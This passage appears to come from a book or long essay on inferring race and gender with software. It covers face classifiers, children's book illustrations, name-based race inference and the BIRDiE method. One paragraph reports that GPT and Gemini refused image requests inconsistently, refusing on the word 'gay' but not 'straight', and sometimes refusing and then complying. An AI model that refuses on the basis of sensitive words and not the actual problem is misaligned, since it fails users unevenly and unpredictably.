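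Large counts have also produced some of the best evidence for the critics' own view of gender. Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee (2018) measured how easily one can infer characters' grammatical gender from the words used to describe them. According to *Crossing the Gender Binary* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2026), the 2018 study found that this became harder over two centuries, which means that fiction came to describe men and women in more similar terms. An earlier study by Underwood and Bamman found the same trend in novels from 1780 to 1989, and Mandell approves of it because it treats gender as something that changes.

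The researchers needed a two-way label to show that the difference between the two groups was shrinking. Mislabelling Vance would hardly affect a trend across so many books. An error that grows over time is a bigger risk. If software linked pronouns to characters less accurately in modern novels, descriptions of men and women would get mixed up, and gender would seem harder to infer even if the writing had not changed.

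Liu and colleagues avoid labelling characters. They took 336 works of science fiction and 700 general novels, mostly from 1910 to 2000, hid words such as "man", "woman" and "person", and had a language model propose the five most likely replacements. In general fiction, 16.8% of the replacements for "woman" were masculine, and 8.2% of those for "man" were feminine. In science fiction, neutral replacements for both words were two to three percentage points more common. The model was also much more likely to propose words for race, religion or sexuality in place of "woman" than in place of "man". The results partly reflect the model's training text. Because the method does not label characters, it cannot misgender them, but it also cannot identify which novels have a heroine.

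## Labelling people from pictures

The boarding-house passage doesn't give the cook's race or gender, so the cook was left out of every count. An illustrator would have to choose an appearance for the cook, and software could then label the drawing even though the text gives no label. That label would reflect what the illustrator imagined, just as a label based on an author's photograph reflects only how the author looked. Larsen's friend Carl Van Vechten photographed her in 1934. Anyone who assigns her a race from that portrait is doing much the same as Clare Kendry's husband, who judged his wife's race by her appearance.

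### From a face to a label

Most systems work in four steps:

1. A detector draws a box around each face in the picture.
2. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, turns the pixels in the box into a list of numbers that summarise the face.
3. The network converts those numbers into a probability for each category on a fixed list.
4. The program stores the most likely category.

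If the network gives a drawn face a 41% probability of being white, 35% of being Latino and 24% of being Black, the program stores "White", even though the network gave a 59% probability that the character was not white.

The network learns its categories from labelled pictures. One widely used set, UTKFace, has more than 20,000 photographs, each with an age, one of two genders and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others", which includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Annotators checked these labels by looking at the photographs, so the labels record perceived identity. The network's accuracy score therefore measures how often it agrees with the annotators, who may have been wrong about the people in the pictures.

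### Counting faces in children's books

In *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues used this method on 1,130 children's books that had won or been runners-up for one of 19 American awards. They compared a "Mainstream" collection, from the Newbery and Caldecott awards, with a "Diversity" collection from awards that highlight particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King award for African American books. They estimated that labelling the books' 162,872 pages by hand would have taken over 16,000 hours and cost at least $244,000.

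Drawings were the main technical problem. Most face software learned from photographs, but about 80% of the images in children's books are drawings. According to *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, a companion technical paper, existing tools miss many of the drawn faces and misclassify others. The researchers marked 5,403 drawn faces by hand and trained their own detector on them. It found 76.8% of the faces (its recall), and 93.4% of the boxes it drew contained a face (its precision). At those rates, in books with 1,000 faces, it would miss about 232 and put boxes around about 54 things that were not faces. The training faces all came from Newbery and Caldecott books, so the detector may work less well on styles of drawing that are more common in the Diversity collection.

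The researchers had no large set of drawings labelled by race, gender and age, so they trained that part of the system on UTKFace. On photographs, its precision was 90.6% and its recall 89.0%. But in a sample the researchers checked for a 2021 draft of the study, 84.2% of the faces were drawings, so these figures apply to only about one face in six. The system also took its categories from UTKFace, but merged "Asian" with "Indian" and renamed the residual category "Latinx + Others", so a correctly labelled Moroccan character would count in the same group as a Mexican one. It had no category for Indigenous characters.

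Adukia and colleagues also labelled a 400-page school reading book by hand and found the same broad patterns as the software: more than half the characters were male, and dark skin was less common than light. This agreement supports the overall proportions, but it doesn't show how often the software labelled individual faces correctly. The human labels were also biased, because the labellers' own identities influenced the race they assigned to characters.

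The study found that Black and Latino people were underrepresented in the mainstream books compared with their share of the population, though the share of Black characters rose over time. Women and girls appeared more often in the pictures than in the text. The researchers suggest that some books include them symbolically, drawing them into scenes without giving them much of the story. Counting only pictures would make these books look more balanced than counting pronouns and names.

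### Measuring skin colour instead of race

Adukia and colleagues measured skin colour separately from race. For each face, the software isolates the skin, sorts its pixels into five groups of similar colours and discards the two smallest groups, which are usually shadows, highlights or bits of hair. It then calculates a weighted average,

T = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃

where *L* is the lightness of each remaining colour, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and *w* is its share of the remaining pixels. If the three colours have lightness values of 70, 60 and 50 and cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the skin, the face scores 35 + 18 + 10, or 63. The researchers call this score the "perceptual tint".

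After allowing for the decade, faces in the Diversity collection were about 10 points darker than mainstream ones. Among characters the software had labelled as the same race, those in mainstream books also tended to have lighter skin. For example, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that characters labelled Asian were lighter on average in the mainstream books. Children were also lighter than adults, by 5.5 points in the mainstream books and 6.2 in the Diversity collection. The researchers know of no biological reason for this, and wonder whether illustrators use brightness to suggest innocence.

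A race label could not have revealed the difference within races, because it gives every Black character the same value. If a publisher doubled its number of Black characters but drew them all with light skin, a count by race would show only the increase. This matters because people with darker skin face discrimination beyond what they face for their race. The continuous score also avoids arguments about where to draw the lines between categories, although the researchers divided it into three bands for some of their charts.

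Errors in the race labels could still distort the comparison within races in either direction. If the software labels light-skinned Black characters white, the characters still labelled Black will be darker on average than Black characters really are, and the difference between the collections could look too small. If it also labels some darker characters white, and the Diversity books have more of them, the average skin color of "white" characters in that collection will look too dark. Adukia and colleagues point out that the software applies the same rules to both collections, but its error rates can still differ if one collection has a different mix of photographs and drawings.

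Skin colour is easier to measure than race, but still not simple. The researchers got a usable reading for only 81% of detected faces. They counted a colour as human skin if it had at least as much red as green, and at least as much green as blue. This rule was right 82.1% of the time. The rule excludes green monsters, but would accept a brown bear if the detector had found its face. In a black-and-white photograph, such as Van Vechten's of Larsen, the score depends heavily on lighting and exposure. People may do no better. In an article on the economist Emily Oster's website, the researchers report that human raters of skin colour were not very consistent.

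The score also omits social connections that a race label would keep. An illustration of Clare Kendry that followed Larsen's description would have a high tint. That would fit her better than "Black" or "white" does, but it would not connect her with Irene or Harlem. Storing both the tint and a race label would preserve more than either alone.

### The people whom face software gets wrong

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each classifier was right about roughly nine in ten faces, but the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sorted the faces by skin type because the meaning of racial categories varies between countries.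 They also found that common sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a company could score well on them without noticing the problem.

More varied photographs can reduce errors of this kind, but they do much less for people whom the categories leave out. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all treated gender as having two values, and most treated it as fixed and as something the body reveals. Under those assumptions, a trans person is either treated as an error or goes unrecognised. Adding a "non-binary" category would not solve this, because people of any gender can have any kind of face, just as they can have almost any name.

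In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker compared the gender labels given by commercial services with the tags people had put on 2,450 of their own Instagram photographs, such as #woman, #transman or #agender. The services were right for about 98% of women and men who did not use a trans tag, 87% of trans women and 70% of trans men. They were wrong about every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person, because they offered only two labels. The labels could be defended as descriptions of how people look, since some of these people would look like a man or a woman to most strangers. That is reasonable if a customer wants to know what strangers perceive, but a customer who stores the label as the person's gender is misusing it. The word "male" doesn't show whether it records appearance or gender identity.

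In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender and age from its face analysis service, but other companies continued to offer them. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) tested Clarifai and Amazon's Rekognition on 400 photographs, half of people with Down syndrome and half of people without it. Both services labelled 85% of the males with Down syndrome correctly, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the males without it. All the males they mislabelled were children or teenagers. About 5% of the labels for males with Down syndrome were wrong even though the software's confidence was 99% or higher, so a strict confidence threshold would not have caught these mistakes.

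Clarifai's average accuracy on age hid a bias. It chose the right age band for 48% of the people with Down syndrome and 49% of the others, but among people in their twenties, it put 17 of the 51 with Down syndrome in a younger band, compared with two of the 25 without it. It put three of those 17 in the band for ages three to nine, and neither of the other two below ten. Treating disabled adults as children is an old prejudice, and a program that used these labels to choose books or advertisements would repeat it.

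Rondina and colleagues used a small sample. They took the photographs of people with Down syndrome from web searches and stock libraries, while the others were mostly pictures of famous people from UTKFace, which the companies may have used to train their services. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the choice of photographs. The study also illustrates flattening. The services had no label for disability, so they could misjudge a person's age because of Down syndrome but could not record that the person had it.

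### Models that read images

Newer systems don't need a separate network for each trait. An image-reading language model takes a picture and a written question, so the prompt determines the categories, as it does when a model labels authors by name. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small models whose weights are public, all four of which are older than the best current models.

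| Task, from images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two answers allowed) | 97–98% | 94–99%, with one score of 49% |
| Age, within five years | 54–63% | 33–53% |
| Skin type, within one step on a six-step scale | 88–90% | 43–54% |
| Country, from a set of seven | 83% | 18–39% |

The gender scores are high, but so were the overall scores in 2018, and an average does not show whether accuracy is still lower for darker-skinned women. The models were much less accurate on age, especially for older people. On one of the two datasets, the open models got the age right for 8% to 32% of people aged 70 or over, and Gemini for 40%.

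The open models' skin-type scores give little reason to think that these models can tell skin types apart. Elobaid used the same number of pictures for each of the six types and accepted an answer one step away from the correct type, so a program that answered "type three" every time would have scored 50%. The open models did about as well as that. The country scores may partly reflect clues from the room or the clothing, because the models received whole images, not cropped faces.

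Some models refuse requests about identity inconsistently. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT and Gemini models were asked to alter pictures of people to give them a different identity. The models refused more often when the prompt included "gay" than when it included "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or white ones. GPT sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one. There is a good reason to refuse these requests, since gay people have no particular look and a model that complied would probably have to draw a stereotype. But the same reason applies to "straight", which suggests that the models were reacting more to a sensitive word than to the problem with the request.

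### Using the labels to check for bias

The strongest case for labelling faces comes from people who want to find bias in software. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves needed labels for gender and skin type to show which women the companies' products failed. The same need exists on a much larger scale for the collections of web images used to train image models.

One such collection, LAION-400M, pairs about 400 million web images with their accompanying text. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of people in almost 200 million of its pictures. They could not pay humans to label that many, so they had three image-reading models label samples of a few million. They kept only images on which all three models agreed, apart from some images of mixed groups, and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest.

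The classifier matched the three models' labels for 97.2% of test images on gender and 87.4% on race. These scores are inflated because the test images were mostly ones on which the three models had already agreed, which left out many ambiguous faces. A more informative comparison is with two human annotators, whose kappa with each other on race was only 0.654. The classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638, so by that measure it was almost as good as another person. When a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes guessed their gender from their clothes.

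When Girrbach and colleagues discarded the race labels the classifier was least sure of, the share of people labelled white rose, so an audit that kept only confident labels would have made the collection look whiter. They kept the uncertain labels because discarding them did not change their findings.

With the labels, they found that men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related text more often than expected from their numbers. They also found that how often images of men and women appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two models trained on the data. Researchers had long suspected this link but lacked the labels to measure it.

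Perceived identity is the right kind of label for this purpose because an image model learns from how people look, not how they identify. But the models that produced the labels also learned from web images and may have absorbed the same associations. If they were more likely to label a man in a police photograph as Black, part of the link between Black men and crime would come from the labels. The human check on 648 images makes a large effect of this kind less likely, although the sample was balanced by gender and race, not by subject.

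Labels of perceived identity suit generated pictures even better, since the people in them have no actual gender for a label to get wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a test in which image generators drew people in various professions without being told their gender. Another program then decided whether each of the 965 images showed a man. A human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 images. Most of the disagreements were about unclear pictures, such as one with a hidden face, where the human was more willing to guess.

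These audits publish findings about collections of images, so a wrong label does little harm to the person in the picture. But the individual labels still exist, and most of the people in LAION-400M don't know they have one. Girrbach and colleagues give access to the labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical concerns.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some labelling of this kind. It bans the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

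The list leaves out gender, age and disability, so the ban does not cover the services that misgendered trans men or mistook adults with Down syndrome for children. The Act does classify systems that infer other sensitive or protected traits from biometric data as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight.

The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police work. The dataset exemption seems to protect audits like the one of LAION-400M, provided the images were lawfully collected, which people dispute for much of the material on the web. Without it, the law would have forbidden one of the main ways of checking whether image software treats racial groups differently.

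The ban covers few of the methods used on books. Names, novels and drawings of fictional characters are not biometric data, so Adukia and colleagues' work on illustrations would be unaffected. A company that guessed authors' race from their jacket photographs to fill a field in a catalogue would probably break the rule. Guessing from surnames would not break it, although it would be more likely to label Nella Larsen white. European data protection law restricts both methods.

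## From individual labels to totals and comparisons

People usually want identity labels so they can answer questions about groups. A library director may want to know what percentage of the library's novels are by Black authors, and a publisher's staff may want to know whether the company pays women smaller advances. To find out, an analyst counts the labels or compares averages between groups. This loses information even when every label is right, and wrong labels can cause a large error in the answer.

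Suppose a library has 100 novels, 50 by Black authors and 50 by women. A chart with one bar for each group gives no clue to how many are by Black women. There could be 50, if the same authors are in both bars, or none, if every Black author is a man. In general, if *A* of *N* books are by members of one group and *B* are by members of another, the number by people in both groups is

at least max(0, *A* + *B* − *N*) and at most min(*A*, *B*)

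For small groups, the lower limit on the overlap is almost always zero. If Black authors wrote eight of the 100 novels, women would have to have written more than 92 before a reader could tell from the chart that a Black woman wrote any of them. The bar charts in vendors' diversity audits don't show the overlap either.

### The General Motors case

The same gap decided a 1970s lawsuit that Crenshaw (1989) made famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, which laid off the newest workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession. The court would not let the five sue on behalf of Black women, as distinct from women or Black people. According to *Intersectionality*, a legal article that discusses the case, the court reasoned that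 General Motors had hired white women before 1964, so it had apparently not discriminated by sex. It told the plaintiffs to join a race discrimination suit that included Black men. In effect, the court looked at one total for women and another for Black workers, and neither showed that Black women were missing.

Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar, introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe how race and sex can combine to harm Black women in ways that Black men and white women do not experience. Crenshaw compared this harm to an accident at a crossroads, where the cars may have come from either road or from both.

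Courts later became more open to combined claims, but plaintiffs who brought them seem to have fared badly. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015), an article on the main US law against job discrimination, cites a sample of rulings made without a trial. Employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of job discrimination cases in general. Some plaintiffs with multiple claims may have had weak cases and listed every ground they could think of, so the figures are only suggestive.

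The sociologist Leslie McCall, in *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), sorted the ways researchers handle combinations of categories into three approaches. "Anticategorical" researchers distrust the categories themselves because they think lives are too complicated for them. They might write about Nella Larsen without settling whether to call her Black, Danish or both. "Intracategorical" researchers study one neglected group closely, such as Black women novelists in 1920s New York, and look for the variety within it. "Intercategorical" researchers accept the existing categories provisionally and compare all the groups formed by combining them, such as Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

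McCall favoured the intercategorical approach for research on inequality, since nobody can measure a pay gap without deciding who is in each group. Of her three approaches, it is the only one that calls for labelling large numbers of people. Correctly labelling a novelist as a Black woman still leaves out just as much of her particular life, but it lets a chart show whether Black women are included.

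### Groups too small to compare

Giving every combination of traits its own bar leaves few authors in each, because each extra yes-or-no trait doubles the number of combinations. Parkinson's spreadsheet at Bradford College recorded eight traits for 671 authors. Even if each trait had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations, with an average of fewer than three authors in each. Most of the bars would be empty or contain one person.

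Crenshaw describes another case in which small numbers hurt the plaintiff. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated by race and sex in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women, so she had to make her case with statistics on Black women alone instead of the company's overall figures for women. By contrast, the women at General Motors lost because the court refused to consider Black women separately.

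Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a publisher brings out 50 novels a year and, over the long run, 4% are by Black women. That averages two a year, but by chance about 13% of years would have none (0.96 to the 50th power). A journalist who compared one of those years with the next could report a breakthrough even though the long-run rate had not changed.

A similar problem appears in scientific journals, where some articles now include a "citation diversity statement" reporting the gender that software inferred for the authors they cite. The statement in *Cognitive phenotype of juvenile absence epilepsy*, a medical study, reports that 11.63% of its references had women as both first and last author, and 46.51% had men in both places. These percentages fit a total of only 43 references, five of them with women in both places. One wrong label would move a figure by more than two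 points, so the two decimal places suggest far more precision than the data can support. The statement does keep the first and last authors' genders together, which separate totals would not, and it warns that the method cannot account for non-binary people.

Privacy is another reason to avoid tiny groups. If a publisher reports that it has one disabled Black novelist, her colleagues will know who she is. For the same reason, the Census Bureau removes any count below five from its table of surnames and races. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, the researchers replaced the missing counts with zeros, so an author whose surname has only three Black bearers gets a zero probability of being Black.

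In *Intersectional inequalities in science*, Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) studied 1.6 million first authors who published articles from the United States between 2008 and 2019. They inferred race from surnames and gender mainly from first names, then combined both with the authors' fields. They found few Black, Latina and white women in physics, mathematics and engineering, and many in health and psychology. Asian women were numerous in chemistry and biomedical research but few in the social sciences. Counting all women together in each field would have hidden this difference.

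Kozlowski and colleagues dropped American Indian and Alaska Native authors, whom they estimated at 0.69% of the total, and authors of two or more races, at 1.76%. Together these are the equivalent of about 39,000 people. Surnames are a poor guide to membership of either group, so including these authors could have produced spurious results. The decision is defensible, but it removes the people for whom combinations matter most, including anyone with parents like Larsen's who ticks both boxes.

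Dropping or merging a small group can hide real harm. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites Scottish health service records, in which poor ethnicity data masked a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. One possible remedy is to pool several years of data, or several publishers' lists, until a group is large enough to report. Pooling makes the figure steadier but hides changes from year to year.

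### Hard labels and the missing Black authors

The labels discussed so far have all been right. But most analysts who infer race from names use hard labels, keeping only the most likely category for each name. Some also discard every name below a confidence threshold.

The surname Lee shows how much the totals depend on the counting method. In the table used by *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, 43.8% of people named Lee are Asian, 37.3% white, 16.9% Black and 2.0% Hispanic. Given 100 authors named Lee, a program that picks the most likely category counts them all as Asian, while one that requires 90% confidence leaves them all unclassified. Adding up the probabilities gives 44 Asian, 37 white, 17 Black and 2 Hispanic authors, which is roughly right if these authors resemble other people named Lee.

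These mistakes don't cancel out in the totals, because a program that labels every Black person named Smith as white labels few white people as Black. Some of the surnames that Black and white Americans share have a painful history. Enslaved people whose owners sold them away from their families often kept the old surname in the hope that relatives could find them.

Pipal and colleagues cite Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that thresholds undercount Black people by about 19% and overcount white people by 16%. The size of the error depends on the threshold. Using surnames alone, *Avoiding bias* found too many white people and too few Black people at every threshold. Asian people were overrepresented at thresholds between 90% and 96%, then suddenly underrepresented above that. A researcher could therefore change the apparent make-up of a profession by moving the threshold a few points.

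The same threshold is also stricter for some groups than for others. The researchers looked up 300 authors online, 25 for each combination of four racial groups and three ranges of confidence. Labels of "Asian" and "White" were reliable even at 70% to 79% confidence, but "Hispanic" became reliable only above 80% and "Black" only above 90%. Small decisions about the table can also move a name across the 90% threshold. In the census, just over 87% of people named Washington are Black, but the figure in the researchers' table is 91.6%, apparently because they removed the two smallest categories and rescaled the rest.

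*Avoiding bias* recommends adding up the probabilities instead, so that each author counts partly toward several groups. Kozlowski and colleagues used this method in their study of 1.6 million scientists. In their example, a woman's surname gives her a 0.7 probability of being Black, and her article has a 0.8 probability of being about a certain topic. She adds 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8) to the count of Black women in that topic. No individual receives a racial label, which is an advantage for people who never agreed to one.

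One weakness of the method, which its fractions can hide, is that it assumes the split between Black women and Black men within each surname. If half of 1,000 authors named Smith are women, and 23% of all Smiths are Black, the method counts 115 Black women and 115 Black men, whatever the true numbers are. This is the same problem as with the two bars, except that the program has filled in the missing number with a guess.

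Adding up probabilities also pulls each group's share toward its share of the national population, for the same reason that a national table overstates how many Leslies in computer science are women. This method put the Black share of American first authors at 7.2%, which is too high if Black people are underrepresented in science. Pipal and colleagues found the opposite error in their sample of North Carolina voters, a quarter of whom were Black. Adding up surname probabilities gave a Black share of only 15%.

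Authors whose surnames are missing from the census table wrote more than 770,000 of the articles in the study. Giving them the average racial make-up of the other authors leaves the overall percentages unchanged but probably undercounts Asian authors. Most Asian people who earn American doctorates hold temporary visas, and recent arrivals are more likely to have a surname the table lacks.

### Why wrong labels shrink gaps

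Wrong labels can distort a comparison between groups even more than they distort a total. Suppose 20.4% of 1,000 white voters and 73.3% of 1,000 Black voters are registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. If software labels 820 of the Black voters white and makes no other mistakes, and the mislabelled voters are Democrats at the same rate as other Black voters, the measured gap falls to about 29 points.

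Of the 180 voters still labelled Black, 73.3% are Democrats, as before. The group labelled white has grown to 1,820 people, of whom 44.2% are Democrats (204 white and about 601 Black). The gap between the labelled groups is now about 29 points. Nobody's politics have changed, but almost half of the difference has disappeared because the "white" average now includes so many Black voters.

The figure of 820 in 1,000 is realistic. Pipal and colleagues compared several methods with voters' own answers about race, and a surname-only tool labelled 82% of the Black voters in the sample as white. The table gives some of their results. "Neighbourhood" means the census tract, or the county where the researchers couldn't match an address to a tract.

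| Method | Black share of the sample | Gap in Democratic registration | Years by which white voters are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 |
| Hard labels from surname | 5.5% | 19.5 points | 1.2 |
| Hard labels from surname and neighbourhood | 22.7% | 28.9 points | 1.6 |
| Hard labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 |
| Added probabilities from surname and neighbourhood | 22.5% | 22.2 points | 1.0 |
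| BIRDiE with surname | 15.4% | 55.8 points | 5.5 |
| BIRDiE with surname and neighbourhood | 22.8% | 54.9 points | 3.8 |

Across all the tools, hard labels understated the gap in registration by 36% to 65%. The surname tool did worse than in the worked example because the real sample also included Hispanic, Asian and other voters, and the tool put some of them in the wrong group. When neighbourhood was added to surname, hard labels gave nearly the right number of Black voters but still missed almost half the gap. A publisher that used labels from names to compare advances by race could easily conclude that it treats authors more equally than it does.

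Wrong labels can make groups look either more alike or more different than they are. The surname-and-address method mislabels Black people more often in wealthy neighbourhoods, as Argyle and Barber (2024) also found in *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*. The people it labels Black will therefore tend to be poorer than Black people overall, so a comparison of incomes could exaggerate the gap between groups.

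Adding up probabilities, which helped with Lee, did even worse than hard labels on the registration gap, understating it by 58% to 81%. Among 100 voters named Smith, 75 white and 25 Black, about 34 would be Democrats at the same registration rates as before. The method counts each Smith as three quarters white and one quarter Black, whatever the voter's actual race, so both groups come out 34% Democratic and the gap among Smiths disappears. The part of the overall gap that remains comes from differences between surnames.

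This may affect the findings of Kozlowski and colleagues, who reported that in the social sciences, Black, white and Latina women had similar numbers of citations, as did Black and white men in the most cited topics. Black and white authors share many surnames, so fractional counting would tend to make their averages similar even if the true averages differed.

### Estimating a gap without labelling anyone

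McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found a way to use the differences between surnames to recover the gap within them. They call it BIRDiE, short for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. The idea works with two surnames and some school algebra. Suppose that in one county 75% of Smiths are white and 25% Black, while 10% of Washingtons are white and 90% Black. The voter file shows that 33.6% of the Smiths and 68.0% of the Washingtons are Democrats. If *w* and *b* are the Democratic shares of white and Black voters, then

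0.75*w* + 0.25*b* = 0.336

0.10*w* + 0.90*b* = 0.680

The only solution is *w* = 0.204 and *b* = 0.733, which are the true rates, and finding it did not require deciding whether any particular Smith was Black.

BIRDiE does this with thousands of surnames at once. It starts from the probabilities that the surname-and-address method produces, estimates how the outcome varies by race, uses that estimate to revise each person's probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Its statistical model also keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, which solving the equations directly may not do.

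The two equations share a solution only if white Smiths and white Washingtons register as Democrats at the same rate, and Black Smiths and Black Washingtons do too. This is BIRDiE's central assumption, that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in any other trait the analyst includes. Adding up probabilities requires a different assumption, that Black and white people with the same surname in the same place have the same outcome on average. An analyst who adds up probabilities to measure a racial gap therefore comes close to assuming that there is no gap.

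In a test by McCartan and colleagues on a million North Carolina voters, the true gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. Adding up probabilities gave an estimated gap of 24.1 points, hard labels gave 32.5, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. In a separate test by Pipal and colleagues, BIRDiE came within three points of the true gap. Both tests used voters in one state and mainly concerned party registration, so they are weaker evidence about novelists' advances or prizes.

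Analysts can't test the assumption with the data BIRDiE is meant for, because those data don't include race. It can also fail. If an editor rejects manuscripts because of the author's name, the surname affects the outcome directly. McCartan and colleagues point out that adding up probabilities may then be the better method, provided the analyst has all the information the decision-maker had. The analyst comes close to having it when an editor knows only the name and address on an unsolicited manuscript, but not when the editor has met the author.

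Broad categories can also break the assumption and distort the final estimate. "Asian" includes people named Gupta and people named Nguyen, whose families often have different histories and incomes, so a surname can predict an outcome even among Asian people in one town. McCartan and colleagues tested this by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin and rerunning the analysis. The estimated registration rates changed by one percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most. First names would probably cause more trouble, because parents choose them and the choice often reflects social class.

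Some evidence of bias comes from outside elections. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses a simulation of lending in which a similar method appeared unbiased when lenders added a fee directly because of race, but not under "disparate impact", where a rule that never mentions race falls harder on one group. The paper suggests that a violated assumption may explain the difference.

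The estimates also depend on the size of the areas. Pipal and colleagues found that BIRDiE understated the gap by 9 to 12 points when it used only surname probabilities and estimated each county separately. Many counties had too few voters in the sample for the program to separate the groups. Comparing the results of several versions can reveal a problem if they differ widely, but versions that agree may all be wrong.

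BIRDiE can also estimate a gap fairly accurately but get a total wrong. Using surnames alone, it overstated the registration gap by only 2.9 points but put the Black share at 15.4% instead of 25%. Estimating that share accurately would require better evidence than surnames.

The method is a stronger argument for counting than hard labels are. The US tax authority does not ask taxpayers their race, so nobody could look up how use of the mortgage interest deduction differs by race. McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns and estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black and 4.6% of Hispanic filers.

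It also produces a revised probability for each person, and these are hard to defend as labels. In North Carolina, using party registration raised the accuracy of individual predictions from 79.6% to 82.9%, because a Democrat named Smith is more likely to be Black than a Republican named Smith. The same step, applied to novelists and prizes, could raise an author's probability of being Black because they had not won a prize. That does no harm when calculating averages, but a catalogue that labelled authors this way would be treating inequality in prizes as evidence of identity.

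### When the missing labels distort the gap

Among the hard-label methods, Haiku, the language model that left half the voters unlabelled, gave the best estimate of the registration gap and the worst estimate of the age gap. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the estimate from Haiku's labels was 10.3 years.

Pipal and colleagues knew each voter's self-reported race, so they could separate the error caused by unlabelled voters from the error caused by wrong labels. When they recalculated the age gap using the correct races, but only for the voters Haiku had labelled, it was still 4.4 years too large. Most of the error therefore came from the absence of the unlabelled voters, and wrong labels accounted for the other 1.6 years. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the ones it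 did label were younger than average.

Haiku labelled too few Black voters. The usual correction is to give more weight to those it did label, but that would not work here because they were disproportionately young. Filling the gaps with labels from pyethnicity, the program trained on voter files, brought the age gap to 4.2 years, almost exactly right. But it put the registration gap at 26.7 points, which was less accurate than the estimate from Haiku alone.

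The same problem could arise in a study of authors. If software identifies mostly the younger Black novelists and misses many older ones, Black novelists as a group will look like newcomers. A chart of average career length or books published would then show a large racial gap, and part of that gap would come from leaving out the older writers.

BIRDiE is of little use for most authors because it needs American racial data and works best with home addresses. Pipal and colleagues know of no tested equivalent for gender, or for the race of authors outside the United States. They recommend checking the estimate itself on a sample of people whose identities are known, and reporting how many members of each group have no label. For living novelists, that would mean asking a few hundred of them how they identify, then calculating the gap once from their answers and once from the software's labels.

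## What happens after a label is stored

A publisher that asked its novelists how they identify, to check for a pay gap, would end up with a file of their answers. Other people may later copy that file, merge it with other files and use it for purposes nobody originally had in mind. Several scholars have tried to explain how a stored label can then affect the person it describes, but none was writing mainly about authors, so their ideas only partly apply to the book world.

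### People who respond to their labels

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people, unlike quarks, can react to how others classify them. Experts define a kind of person, and institutions sort people into it. Some of those people learn the description and begin to conform to it or resist it. The description then stops fitting, the experts revise it, and the process starts again.

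Hacking's best-known case was multiple personality, a diagnosis that was rare until the 1970s. As more therapists looked for it, patients learned how someone with the diagnosis was supposed to behave. The typical number of personalities per patient rose from two or three to a dozen or more, and experts changed their account of the condition to match.

The #OwnVoices label went through a similar loop in the six years between Corinne Duyvis starting the hashtag and We Need Diverse Books dropping the term. Becky Albertalli's account of coming out under pressure is good evidence that one author responded to the label. Authors who kept quiet, or who gave up on a book to avoid questions about their identity, left no record to count.

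It is harder to say whether labels change what authors write. A novelist whose books sell as "Black Interest" might start writing what buyers of that category expect. Percival Everett satirised this pressure in *Erasure* (2001), in which a Black novelist whom publishers consider not black enough writes a crude parody of ghetto fiction and gets rich. But one novel can't establish how many authors give in to the pressure. Testing that would require comparing the books authors wrote before and after they were labelled, and nobody seems to have done so.

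Changes in counting can also look like looping. Starr and Pao's evidence suggests that most of the multiracial "boom" of 2020 came from the way the Census Bureau coded people's answers. Hacking's theory would explain the boom well if millions of Americans had begun to think of themselves as multiracial because the census offered the option.

### Identities that software assigns

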